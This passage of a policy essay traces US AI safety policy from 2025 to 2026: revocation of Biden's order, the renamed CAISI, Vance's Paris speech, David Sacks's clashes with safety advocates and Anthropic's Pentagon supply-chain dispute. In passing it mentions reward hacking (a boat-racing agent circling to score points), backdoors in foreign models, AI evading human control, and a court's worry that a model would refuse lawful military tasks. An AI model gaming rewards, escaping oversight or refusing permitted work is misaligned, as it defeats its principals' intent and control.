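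The claim is more plausible as a worry about later regulation. The Commerce Department could change the reporting threshold as it saw fit, and a government that collects test results may later want a say in whether a company releases the model. A RAND scientist was circulating a licensing proposal on Capitol Hill six months before Biden signed the order. Anyone who expected reporting to turn into licensing had a reason to stop it early, even if the first requirements were light.

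The administration also wanted AI to be "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". Biden's order did commit AI policy to "advancing equity and civil rights", and it listed discriminatory outputs among the flaws testers should look for. Its defenders would answer that discrimination is illegal whether a person or a program does it. The complaint about ideological bias has little to do with the order's section on weapons, cyberattacks and self-copying models. The order combined the concerns of civil rights groups with those of AI safety advocates, which broadened its support among Democrats and gave Republicans a reason to reject all of it.

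The third reason was competition with other countries, above all China. Biden's order had also called for American leadership in AI, so the two administrations disagreed about how to achieve it. The revocation ended the reporting rule that the safety camp had supported, but neither Executive Order 14179 nor the accompanying White House fact sheet claims that the danger of catastrophe is small or offers another way of managing it.

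### What ended and what survived

The table covers the provisions of Biden's order that mattered most to the safety camp, along with the main rules on the government's own use of AI.

| Provision | Position in January 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Company reports on training, security and test results | One mandatory survey, in 2024 | Ended |
| Quarterly reporting to Commerce | Proposed rule | Ended before it took effect |
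| Cloud companies' reports on foreign customers | Proposed rule | Commerce had not adopted it, but the Trump order behind it stands |
| Homeland Security's AI Safety and Security Board | Meeting since 2024 | Ended when the department dismissed the members of its advisory committees |
| NIST guidance on generative AI and secure software | Completed in July 2024 | Survived as voluntary guidance |
| Energy Department tests for nuclear and other dangers | Under way | Survived |
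| Screening of synthetic DNA orders | Framework complete | Trump ordered a rewrite in May 2025 |
| Rules on agencies' own use of AI | In force | Budget office replaced them in April 2025 and kept much of the content |

The safety camp's main losses are in the first two rows, which list the only provisions that would have let the government demand information from every leading developer. If Congress keeps renewing the Defense Production Act, a later president could send out another survey, as Biden's Commerce Department did within three months of the order.

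Revoking Biden's order also did not undo all of its effects on civil rights. Defense One (2024) credits the order with a final rule applying nondiscrimination requirements in health programmes to AI. That rule enforces the Affordable Care Act, so it was not repealed along with the order.

### The April memoranda

According to Fortune (2025), Biden's budget office had told agencies to stop using AI tools unless they could show the tools were not harming the public. The directive covered uses such as deciding who receives government benefits. The Trump administration replaced it and a companion directive on purchasing with two memoranda dated 3 April 2025, ten days after the deadline.

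The new versions kept more of the Biden-era requirements than the language of the January orders suggested. Agencies still had to appoint chief AI officers and publish lists of their AI uses. The budget office merged Biden's two categories of sensitive system, those affecting rights and those affecting safety, into a single "high-impact" category. Agencies still had to test such a system and assess its likely effects before using it. Once it was in use, they had to monitor it, keep a human accountable and offer people a way to appeal. They had to stop using any system that did not comply. The budget office dropped the specific duties to look for and reduce algorithmic discrimination, and it told agencies to favour AI made in America.

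This is partly because Congress had passed laws in 2020 and 2022 requiring such guidance, and Trump himself had issued the first order on agencies' use of AI in December 2020. He boasted about that order in his January 2025 fact sheet. The memoranda applied to a company's products only when the government bought or used them, so they hindered the accelerationists very little and could not replace the reports the safety camp had lost.

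### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

Vice President Harris announced the US AI Safety Institute in London two days after Biden's order, which had assigned AI safety work to NIST and other agencies without creating an institute. Commerce set up the institute inside NIST, and its tasks included the guidance on red-team testing that the order called for. In late 2024 it worked with its British counterpart to test new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before their release, under voluntary agreements it had signed with the companies that August.

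The institute therefore survived the revocation, but it had no statute of its own. More than 60 companies and organisations, including OpenAI and Anthropic, had asked Congress in October 2024 to make it permanent, and Congress had not done so. Its best protection in January 2025 was the support of some of the companies whose models it tested.

Elizabeth Kelly, the director of the U.S. AI Safety Institute, who had helped write Biden's order, left in early February. Later that month Axios reported that NIST was preparing to dismiss nearly 500 probationary employees, including some at the institute. In March NIST dismissed dozens of people across the agency. These figures show that the institute was vulnerable, but not how many of its testers lost their jobs.

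In March Wired reported that NIST's new agreement for members of the institute's research consortium, a group of companies, universities and nonprofits, no longer listed "AI safety", "responsible AI" or "AI fairness" among the skills they should contribute. The agreement asked members to prioritize reducing "ideological bias", and it dropped work on labelling AI-generated content and tracing its origin. Researchers who studied discrimination had the most to lose, while safety researchers who studied weapons or hacking could carry on much as before.

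On 3 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. He complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". Under its new mandate, CAISI was nevertheless to sign voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified tests for national security risks, including those involving cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also kept the institute's role as industry's main point of contact in the government for testing, which Biden had assigned in a national security memorandum in October 2024. Its tasks of evaluating foreign models, including for hidden backdoors, and resisting "burdensome" regulation of American technology by other governments clearly fit the new administration's priorities.

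CAISI's next work suggests that most of the testing capacity had survived. In September 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each described joint work in which CAISI and its British counterpart had found security weaknesses in their systems. At the end of that month CAISI published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which it judged less capable than leading American models and much easier for attackers to hijack. An office that had lost most of its technical staff would have struggled to do this. CAISI may still have been doing less than the institute would have done with the same director, a growing budget and a friendlier White House.

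The more serious loss was the government's power to compel companies to share information. The institute could never demand access, but it had worked alongside a mandatory Commerce survey. After January 2025 the government depended on what developers chose to show it, and the 2024 agreements covered only OpenAI and Anthropic. CAISI's mandate also left out one of the three dangers that Biden's order had named, a model that evades human control. Lutnick introduced his list of risks with "such as", so CAISI could still choose to study that danger, but it had no instruction to do so.

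## JD Vance's Paris speech and its effect abroad

On 11 February 2025, three weeks after Trump revoked Biden's AI order, Vice President JD Vance, a former venture capitalist, presented the administration's view of AI to foreign governments at the AI Action Summit in Paris. The summit was the third in a series that began at Bletchley Park. Over the next four months, several governments that had supported AI safety work dropped the word "safety" or relaxed their plans for regulation, though most had begun to change their approach before he spoke.

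### A summit that France had already recast

The British had called their 2023 meeting the AI Safety Summit. President Emmanuel Macron left "safety" out of the title of his summit, and his organisers hoped to attract investment to Europe's AI companies, according to the Associated Press' *JD Vance rails against 'excessive regulation' of AI at Paris summit* (2025). France eventually announced commitments of more than €109 billion, according to *France's AI Action Summit* by CSIS, a Washington think tank.

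France changed its position on AI regulation before Trump's second term. *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) dates the change to late 2023, when France joined Germany and Italy in opposing rules on general-purpose models in the AI Act, the European Union's main AI law. Only 18 months earlier, France had proposed extending the Act to such models. Meanwhile, the French start-up Mistral had raised €105 million. One of its co-founders, Cédric O, a former minister in Macron's government, warned that the cost of complying with the Act could kill the company.

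The summit's declaration had a similar emphasis. Transformer published a draft beforehand in *Leaked* and criticized it for barely mentioning AI's risks and not following up on promises from the earlier summits. Herbie Bradley, who had worked at the UK AI Safety Institute, found nothing concrete in it about government testing. Four days before the speech, Reuters' *Trump's Paris AI summit delegation to not include AI Safety Institute staff* (2025) cited three people as saying that the American delegation would leave out the US institute's technical staff.

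### What Vance argued

Vance spoke for about fifteen minutes. He opened by saying he had come to discuss "AI opportunity", not AI safety. In the transcript in Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025), he uses the word "safety" five times: once to set aside the topic of the earlier summit, once to mock "hand-wringing", twice to describe rules that large companies ask for, and finally to concede that not all concerns about safety "go out the window".

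Vance then made four points. The United States would keep its lead in AI and be other countries' preferred partner. It would avoid excessive regulation, which could kill the industry just as it was taking off. American AI would be free from ideological bias and not become a tool of censorship. And AI would make workers more productive without replacing them.

To contrast safety with opportunity is to assume that precautions harm the industry more than they protect it. People who accept this assumption and people who reject it both cite the history of nuclear power. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), a history of British AI policy, suggests that the biggest threat to the AI industry could be a disaster like the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, which did lasting damage to public trust in nuclear energy. According to Hausenloy (2025), an AI policy researcher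 writing in UnHerd, accelerationists think instead that exaggerated fears led to regulation that crippled a useful technology. The two sides disagree partly about whether accidents or regulation did more harm to nuclear power, and partly about whether AI resembles it.

Vance said that those demanding the strictest regulation were very often established companies, and he urged governments to check whom a proposed safety rule would benefit. Cruz had made much the same complaint about Biden's order, but Vance made it as vice president to delegations from around 100 countries.

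Vance's suspicion of large companies that ask for regulation fits 2023, when Altman asked Congress for it, better than 2024, when OpenAI, IBM and Meta all opposed rules on frontier models. In *Emergency blog post*, a response to the speech, the former OpenAI policy researcher Brundage agreed that governments should be wary of industry capture. But he pointed out that people outside the large companies also expect serious risks soon, and that executives kept warning of catastrophe even though the new administration gave them little incentive to. Vance's question about who benefits is fair to ask of any rule, but a rule can help incumbents and also protect the public.

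Vance invited other countries to copy the American approach and warned that America would not accept governments "tightening the screws" on its technology companies. His examples were the EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates how online platforms handle content, and its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which he said burdened small firms with endless legal costs. He did not name the AI Act. He also told governments not to buy cheap technology from authoritarian regimes, an obvious reference to China, though he did not name it either.

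Vance promised American workers higher wages and a "seat at the table" in the government's major AI decisions. His reasons for optimism were that AI's first uses mostly supplement human work, that schools would teach people to use it, and that restricting immigration would help American workers. He did not explain who would represent workers or what the government would do if his forecast proved wrong.

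Vance closed with a story about holding a sabre that had belonged to the Marquis de Lafayette. He said such weapons are dangerous in the wrong hands and serve liberty in the right ones. The comparison covers the danger that a criminal or hostile state will misuse AI, but not the safety camp's fear that a system will act against its owner's wishes, since a sabre cannot act by itself.

### How a speech can change what others say

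A speech changes no law, but when a vice president adopts a camp's language, its allies can cite that language as government policy instead of their own opinion. Advocates did so at once. R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* praised him for rejecting European-style regulation. On 3 March, Richards (2025), a policy director at the US Chamber of Commerce, called the speech a "much-needed paradigm shift" and listed the ways it matched the chamber's goals.

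Officials who need something from Washington have a reason to avoid the other camp's language once the vice president has mocked it, even if their work stays the same. Foreign governments had a lot to lose that month. Trump announced tariffs on steel and aluminium during the summit, and later in February he signed an order describing plans to use tariffs against foreign measures, such as digital services taxes, that harmed American companies.

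The word "safety" already had a bad reputation among some American conservatives. In 2024 Kara Frederick, a former director of technology policy at the Heritage Foundation who later joined Trump's staff, called it "radioactive in some very conservative circles" (quoted by Ritchie and colleagues). In Paris, Vance brought this negative view of the term to an international audience.

If the speech itself had an effect, foreign governments should have changed course after 11 February, and the language they used to describe their work should have changed more than the work itself. Officials rarely admit to bowing to foreign pressure, so the timing of policy changes and earlier drafts of policy documents are better evidence than their denials.

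### The declaration

The United States and Britain declined to sign the summit's declaration, which France, China, India and others signed. CSIS counts 61 signatories, including regional blocs.

The speech cannot have affected the declaration's text much. The Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025) shows that EU member states had approved it by the evening of 6 February. The version the Council circulated the next day credited the Bletchley and Seoul summits with essential progress on AI safety, promised to make AI inclusive and sustainable, and mentioned gender equality and linguistic diversity. The opening of the adopted declaration, in Digital Watch's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), closely matches that version.

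The American government gave no immediate reason for refusing to sign the summit declaration, according to Reuters' *US, Britain have not signed Paris AI summit declaration*. It reportedly disliked the emphasis on multilateralism and the references to inclusivity and diversity. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, treats the objection to diversity as widespread speculation. Such an objection would be consistent with the orders Trump signed in January. Transformer had asked before the summit whether his administration would accept language about inclusivity and diversity, so the speech and the refusal are best understood as results of the same policy.

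Britain gave nearly the opposite reason for refusing to sign. The government told the BBC that it agreed with much of the declaration but thought the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. The BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* also quotes a spokesperson denying that the decision was "about the US". Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, found it hard to say what the government disagreed with. UKAI, a trade association, welcomed the refusal partly because it kept open the chance to work closely with American partners.

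On the day of the speech, Starmer's spokesperson was still describing discussions as ongoing, so last-minute American influence is possible. Britain seems very unlikely to have refused to sign a declaration that Washington had accepted. But any such influence would have come from the American refusal to sign, and Vance's speech would have mattered little. RUSI notes that several other countries from the Bletchley process also declined, which suggests that the text itself had weaknesses.

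### From "Safety" to "Security" in London

On 14 February, three days after the speech, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Kraus notes that the institute also said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, although in 2023 it had promised to study bias and misinformation. American conservatives objected most to those subjects.

Ritchie and colleagues think the institute's basic aims have not changed. They link its new name to Trump's victory, without mentioning the speech, and suggest that ministers may have wanted their message to match that of their allies. They know the institute well but are not neutral, because they work at the Centre for the Governance of AI, which cooperates with the institute and which Cruz had accused of improper foreign influence.

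The British government had been shifting its priorities towards growth for months. Labour had won the 2024 election promising binding rules for the companies that build the most powerful models, then put off the legislation, possibly for fear of losing American investment. In January 2025 it replaced the chair of the competition regulator, whose plans for promoting growth it considered inadequate. It also published an "AI Opportunities Action Plan" that month, so it was already using "opportunity" as a slogan before Vance did in Paris.

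Governments seldom rename a public body in three days, so British ministers had probably decided to rename the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute before Vance spoke. The renaming is still better evidence of American influence than the other changes are, because Britain dropped the word "safety" but kept most of the institute's work. The likely cause is the general attitude of the Trump administration, which renamed its own institute in June. The new name also suited the British government's own concerns, since much of the institute's work was on misuse of AI for cyberattacks and biological weapons.

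### The European liability proposal

The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to help people harmed by AI win compensation. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence, and in some cases could have presumed that a company's fault had caused the harm. On 11 February 2025, the day Vance spoke, the Commission adopted its work programme for the year, which marked the proposal for withdrawal. The Commission said it foresaw no agreement on the directive.

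The speech did not cause the withdrawal, because a programme of that kind takes much longer than a day to prepare. France had been questioning the directive well before Trump's election, and Semafor's *US, UK refuse to sign AI safety declaration at international summit* (2025) described Europe as already having second thoughts. American pressure in general may have played a part. In January, Trump had told the World Economic Forum that European fines on Apple, Google and Meta were "a form of taxation". But the Commission also had its own reasons to drop a proposal that governments would not pass.

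Vance did not persuade his hosts to give up regulation. At the same summit, Macron argued that AI needed rules to move forward. The AI Act remained law that spring, although Sweden's prime minister called for a pause in applying it and the Trump administration lobbied against its implementation.

### The G7's prosperity statement

In June 2025 the leaders of the G7, a group of seven large democracies including the United States, met in Alberta, Canada, and issued a statement on AI for prosperity. Kraus found that the statement never uses the word "safety" and that its main concerns were the strain on power grids and the risk that some people would miss out on the technology. The group's 2023 voluntary code of conduct for AI developers had covered tests for biological threats and for models that copy themselves.

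The G7 statement came four months after the speech, so the United States may have influenced it. Any influence would have been more direct than a wider change in attitudes, because G7 statements need every member's agreement and American negotiators could block language they disliked. Canada, the host, had particular reason to avoid a quarrel, since Trump had talked of annexing it. Without the earlier drafts, though, nobody outside the talks can tell whether the Americans removed the word or the hosts never proposed it.

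Kraus considers the Trump administration the chief force behind the wider shift, but not the only one, even though he previously worked at the Center for AI Policy, an American group that campaigned for safety regulation. He also blames competition with China, industry pressure and AI's growing commercial success. Some of his evidence shows that the shift started before the administration took office. NATO began planning faster adoption of new technology in 2024, and the G7's AI statements had been mostly enthusiastic before ChatGPT. The absence of one word from a document about prosperity is also weak evidence of what governments were doing. Several national institutes were still testing models together in 2025, and Britain continued to back an international scientific report on AI safety.

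### How consistent an accelerationist Vance was

Hausenloy reads the Paris speech as an attempt to balance three groups in Trump's coalition: accelerationists who wanted deregulation, security officials who wanted to beat China, and populists who feared for jobs and distrusted Silicon Valley. Vance had ties to all three. On 18 March he spoke at Andreessen Horowitz's American Dynamism Summit and opened by thanking the firm's founders (transcript in The Singju Post, 2025).

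In that speech he tried to reconcile technology investors with populists. He called cheap labour a "crutch" that discouraged companies from innovating, and argued that restricting immigration and bringing factories home would push them to invest in better technology. This argument was consistent with what he had said about workers in Paris, and was much closer to the industrial policy of Trump's other advisers than to effective accelerationism's faith in markets. His promise in Paris to keep advanced AI and chips away from adversaries also conflicted with the interests of accelerationist companies such as Nvidia, which wanted to sell abroad.

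Vance spoke more cautiously about AI's dangers in an interview that the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat published in May 2025. He had read *AI 2027*, a scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and several co-authors, in which AI companies lose control of their systems within a few years. He was still fairly relaxed about jobs, recalling that cash machines had not eliminated bank tellers. He worried more about loneliness and people turning to chatbots for company. He also doubted that the American government could provide full moral leadership on AI and hoped that the Catholic Church would.

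Douthat asked Vance whether the government could pause AI development if the technology seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he did not know, because China might continue while America stopped. In Paris he had treated holding back as a mistake in itself, but here his reluctance depended on what China would do. A month earlier, Hausenloy had argued that Trump should seek an agreement with China modeled on nuclear arms control. An agreement that both sides could verify would answer Vance's stated objection to a pause.

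## David Sacks in the White House and his attacks on safety advocates

While Vance presented the administration's view of AI to foreign governments, David Sacks led its AI policy at home. Sacks, an early PayPal executive, had sold his software company Yammer to Microsoft for $1.2 billion and co-founded a venture capital firm, Craft Ventures. He also co-hosted *All-In*, a podcast in which four technology investors discuss business and politics. He held a fundraiser for Trump at his San Francisco home in June 2024, and six months later Trump named him White House "czar" for AI and cryptocurrency. The title gave him few formal powers, so his influence depended on his access to the president and on his public statements, in which he often accused safety advocates of spreading fear for gain.

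### Waivers and investments

Sacks stayed at Craft while serving as a special government employee, a category for temporary experts who may work for the government for up to 130 days in any 365-day period and keep their private jobs. In September 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren and other Democrats asked whether he had exceeded the 130-day limit.

Federal law makes it a crime for officials, including part-time ones, to work on matters that affect their own finances. The authority that appointed an official can waive the rule if it judges the interest too small to affect the official's integrity. The White House gave Sacks two such waivers in 2025, one for crypto in March and one for AI in June. According to the first, he and Craft had sold more than $200 million of digital assets, of which at least $85 million was his.

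In November 2025 the New York Times reported that Sacks still had 708 technology investments, at least 449 of them in companies with ties to AI that his policies could help. Sacks called the story a "nothing burger". His spokeswoman said that he had followed the rules for special government employees, that government ethics officials had told him which kinds of AI holdings to sell, and that the job had cost him money. The Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group, accused him in *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026) of steering AI policy to the industry's benefit.

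The figure of 449 probably exaggerates the conflict, because almost any software company can claim a tie to AI and few would gain much from a single decision. But the waivers covered only what Sacks owned at the time, not what Craft might buy after he left or what his friends owned. A policy that makes AI start-ups in general more valuable helps a venture capitalist even if he has sold his shares.

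### The people around him

Like Sacks, several other officials had worked in technology investing. Sriram Krishnan, the senior White House policy adviser on AI, came from Andreessen Horowitz, as did Scott Kupor, who ran the federal personnel office. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, had worked for the investor Peter Thiel and for Scale AI, a company that prepares training data for AI developers. These officials could bring the accelerationists' arguments into the White House themselves, without an outside campaign.

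Sacks left the czar's post in March 2026 but stayed on as co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, a panel of outside experts. *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda* (Basu, 2026) reported that he kept direct access to Trump. Andreessen, Meta's chief executive Mark Zuckerberg and a second *All-In* host, David Friedberg, also sat on the council. A third host, Chamath Palihapitiya, was among those being discussed as the next AI czar. The fourth, Jason Calacanis, often criticised Trump over inflation and the war with Iran. At the podcast's live summit in September, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, interrupted his interview to take a call from Trump, who told the audience that fears of an AI catastrophe were a "hoax".

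White House spokesman Kush Desai defended this access, telling Basu that Trump listened to many experts. He said Biden had castigated technology leaders, and that Trump's open communication with them was a major reason the American lead had widened.

Wayne Santoro and Gail McGuire's term "institutional activist", meaning a member of a movement who holds office, fits Sacks better than "ally". He made his living from the kind of company the accelerationist camp wants to protect, and he used his post to pursue aims the camp already had, including less regulation, no licensing and faster building. After he left, he endorsed a midterm campaign operation of more than $100 million against candidates who favoured tougher rules. The safety camp had institutional activists of its own under Biden, and Sacks differed mainly in attacking the other camp by name while in office.

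He also had to defend the president's decisions, including some that fit poorly with accelerationism. In June 2026, when a Commerce Department directive led Anthropic to take two of its models offline, Sacks defended the administration's position the next day.

### Jack Clark's essay and Sacks's answer

The best-known clash began with a speech that the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave at The Curve, a conference in Berkeley, and published on 13 October 2025. *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (Clark, 2025) compares humanity to a child who sees frightening shapes in a dark bedroom. The child turns on the light and finds only a pile of clothes, but Clark wrote that people who turn on the light with AI find "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine".

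Clark argued that developers grow these systems more than they design them, and so do not fully understand them. He recalled a program that he and Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, had studied at OpenAI in 2016. In a boat-racing game, it learned to drive in circles and set its boat on fire, because that scored more points than finishing the race. He thought a language model trained to be helpful posed the same problem. He also worried that AI was starting to help design its successors, but he called himself an optimist about the technology.

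Clark's proposals were mild. He wanted the public to force companies to share data on jobs, monitor their products for harm to mental health and publish details of systems that misbehave. He did not propose requiring licences. But one passage invites suspicion. Clark predicted that there would "surely be some crisis", observed that a crisis gives policymakers cover for more ambitious measures, and said that people like him should have policy ideas ready.

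Sacks replied on X the next day that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and was "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Clark found the attack "perplexing" and said that Anthropic and the administration were "extremely lined up" in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*.

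A week later Amodei published a long rebuttal of what he called inaccurate claims. Fortune (2025) noted that he used Vance's words against Sacks, agreeing with the vice president that the country should maximise AI's helpful uses and minimise its harmful ones. He pointed out that Anthropic had praised much of the administration's AI policy, sold to many start-ups and had a Defense Department agreement worth up to $200 million. He also denied that Claude, Anthropic's model, was politically biased, which 404 Media summed up as a promise to the administration that it was not woke. Reid Hoffman, the LinkedIn co-founder and a prominent Democratic donor whose venture firm had invested in Anthropic, called the company "one of the good guys".

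Regulatory capture works through fixed costs. A rule that costs $1 million a year to obey is trivial for a company with billions in revenue but ruinous for one with $2 million, so a large company may gain from a rule that also burdens itself. This would describe Anthropic's strategy only if the rules it supported fell on small rivals. The main one was SB 53, California's successor to SB 1047, and Newsom had signed it two weeks before Sacks's post. It requires developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but its heaviest duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million, a group that includes Anthropic but not most start-ups.

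The claim that Anthropic was mainly responsible for the state bills is wrong. Scott Wiener wrote both California bills, and safety nonprofits campaigned for them. Anthropic gave the first only lukewarm support and endorsed the second eight months after Wiener introduced it. When New York's legislature passed a similar bill in June 2025, Clark criticised it as too broad. Many other state bills, on subjects such as deepfakes and hiring software, did not concern frontier models.

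A later episode gives Sacks's suspicion more support. In October 2026, a leak revealed a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting privately in Congress. In *AI #191*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called the draft similar to but weaker than another proposal, the FRONTIER Act, and found the company's first explanations unconvincing. Mowshowitz wants strong regulation, so his complaint was that Anthropic had asked for too little. By quietly circulating its own draft, Anthropic was trying to shape the rules that would govern it, but a firm that wanted regulation to keep rivals out would have little reason to propose a weaker bill.

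### The claim of a funded "doomer" network

Sacks had made the accusation before. On *All-In* in May 2025, he said that superintelligence escaping human control and widespread job loss were "legitimate things to worry about" but were "being hyped up to a level that there's simply no evidence for". He then suggested that an agenda lay behind the hype. The quotations come from *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), an article on Freedom Bunker, a site that strongly supports him.

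One of Sacks's examples was a prediction that half of white-collar jobs would soon disappear. Amodei had told Axios that month that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. Sacks made an already alarming forecast sound more extreme by leaving out "entry-level".

He also referred to a "doomer industrial complex", as quoted in Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. "Doomer" is slang for someone who expects AI to end in disaster. The word covers people with very different views, from those who would ban frontier models to Clark, whose company builds them. "Industrial complex" implies that they form an organised and well-funded interest.

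The claim resurfaced in September 2026, when researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning that AI could kill everyone. *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026) reports that Sacks suggested the resignation was "orchestrated". The *All-In* hosts spent much of an episode presenting the reaction to it as an organised doomer campaign. NDTV reported that Coxon had left before his shares in the company vested. The resignation therefore cost him money, though it could still have been planned.

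Part of the claim is true, and there were good grounds for suspecting a small, closely connected group. Open Philanthropy funded much of the safety camp, and its main donor had invested early in Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, joined Anthropic in 2025 and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Elizabeth Kelly went to work at Anthropic after running the US AI Safety Institute.

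But shared money and friendships do not show that anyone directs the group or that its members are insincere. Its members have disagreed in public even about licensing, which Clark opposed in 2023 although it might have protected Anthropic from competition. Clark and Amodei have also been interested in badly behaved AI since 2016, five years before Anthropic existed. The money did not all come from one side of politics either. The first large grant programme of the Future of Life Institute, which organised the call for a pause, was funded with $10 million from Elon Musk, later one of Trump's biggest donors.

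OpenAI suspected that its critics had a different funder. In the month of Sacks's post, reports emerged that it had subpoenaed groups that criticised it, as part of its lawsuit with Musk. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, said a sheriff's deputy had come to his home with a demand for his communications about SB 53 with legislators, students and former OpenAI staff. The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas* quotes his view that the lawsuit was a pretext to intimidate critics. OpenAI said it wanted to know who was funding groups that had opposed its restructuring. OpenAI, a private company, issued the subpoenas through a court, and Sacks had no part in them.

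*Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates* (Zeff, 2025), a TechCrunch article, covered the two episodes together. Safety groups told Zeff that Sacks and OpenAI were trying to intimidate their critics, and many nonprofit leaders would speak only anonymously because they feared retaliation against their organisations. Krishnan had joined in, saying that safety advocates should talk to people who use and sell AI in the real world. That is ordinary political argument, and so was much of what Sacks wrote. But an accusation is more intimidating from a White House official than from a podcast host, because the official works for people who can investigate and penalise. Ted Cruz had already asked the Justice Department to look into one safety nonprofit. In early 2026 the government did penalise Anthropic, in a dispute that began over a contract.

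### The Pentagon's terms and Anthropic's two limits

The Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, began using Claude in March 2025 under a usage policy written for government customers. That September, the department insisted that Claude be available for "all lawful uses". The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* describes a court filing in which Anthropic says it agreed to drop every restriction except the bans on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare. Amodei argued that current models were not reliable enough to select and kill targets without a human.

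The department held that the law and elected officials, not a supplier, should decide how the military uses a tool it has bought. Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge of research and a former Uber executive, described much broader restrictions, telling CNBC in November 2026 that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes his argument that a product puts the department's supply chain at risk if its weapons makers cannot use the product for their work. Both accounts may be accurate, since an offer to drop restrictions is no longer binding once negotiations fail.

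The talks collapsed in February 2026. Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused Anthropic of endangering national security. Hegseth called its conduct a master class in arrogance and betrayal, and said the company had hidden behind the "sanctimonious rhetoric" of effective altruism. On 4 March he sent notices under two laws designating it a supply chain risk, a label the government normally reserves for companies tied to foreign adversaries. The designation barred defence contractors from using Claude in their work for the department.

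OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within hours of the breakdown. It accepted use for all lawful purposes and said the agreement also excluded mass domestic surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force. If so, the department would accept limits resembling Anthropic's, at least when they rested largely on existing law. It probably objected most to a supplier that reserved the right to enforce its own limits.

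### Two laws and two rulings

Anthropic challenged the notices separately, because the two laws send disputes to different courts.

| Law | Risk it covers | Court | Result by late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 U.S.C. 3252, on defence procurement | Sabotage or subversion by "an adversary" | Federal district court in San Francisco | Judge Rita Lin struck the designation down in August |
| 41 U.S.C. 4713, on procurement across government | Sabotage or other manipulation by "any person" | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) | A panel upheld the designation 2–1 on 25 September; Anthropic has asked for a rehearing |

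Lin ruled that the department had violated Anthropic's right to free speech. She found that officials wanted to make "a public example" of the company for its "arrogance" in criticising the government. She also found that they had no articulable basis for believing it would sabotage its model. Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* quotes the decision.

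Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) called the Washington panel's ruling a victory for Trump and the Pentagon. The ruling depended on the phrase "otherwise manipulate" in the second law. The majority read "manipulate" to mean arrange, operate or control, with or without bad intent. Since Anthropic admits that it trains restrictions into Claude, the department could reasonably fear that the model would refuse tasks it was supposed to perform. The judges had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but the law concerned "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026)). They also rejected the company's free speech claim.

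Trump had appointed both judges in the majority. The dissenter, Karen LeCraft Henderson, a George H. W. Bush appointee, did not think the law covered "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". Her reading is the more natural one. A saboteur hides what a product will do, whereas Anthropic told its customer in advance. The majority's reading could also make almost any software that limits its users a supply chain risk. The majority's best answer is that advance notice does not help a commander whose software will not carry out an order in battle.

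On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling had applied a law about hostile foreign actors to ordinary contractors. The government opposed the request on 18 November and denied that the case raised legal questions of broad importance (Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not announced a decision when Morse wrote on 20 November.

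### How much of it was about safety advocacy

The original disagreement was about a contract. Any supplier that refused the Pentagon's terms could have lost its contract, whatever its views on superintelligence. The two limits also overlap only partly with the safety camp's programme. Unreliable autonomous weapons are a safety concern, but opposition to mass surveillance is a civil liberties position that many accelerationists share.

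The penalty is harder to explain as a contract matter, because the department could have just stopped buying Claude. Michael's argument about weapons developers gives a practical reason for extending the ban to contractors, but it does not explain why Hegseth brought up effective altruism, which has no position on the Pentagon's terms of service. Sacks and his allies had spent months describing Anthropic as the public face of that movement. Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for criticizing it over this dispute, which does not establish that officials were punishing the company for its warnings about catastrophe. Anthropic makes the broader claim in its petition, which calls the designation retaliation for its speech about AI safety.

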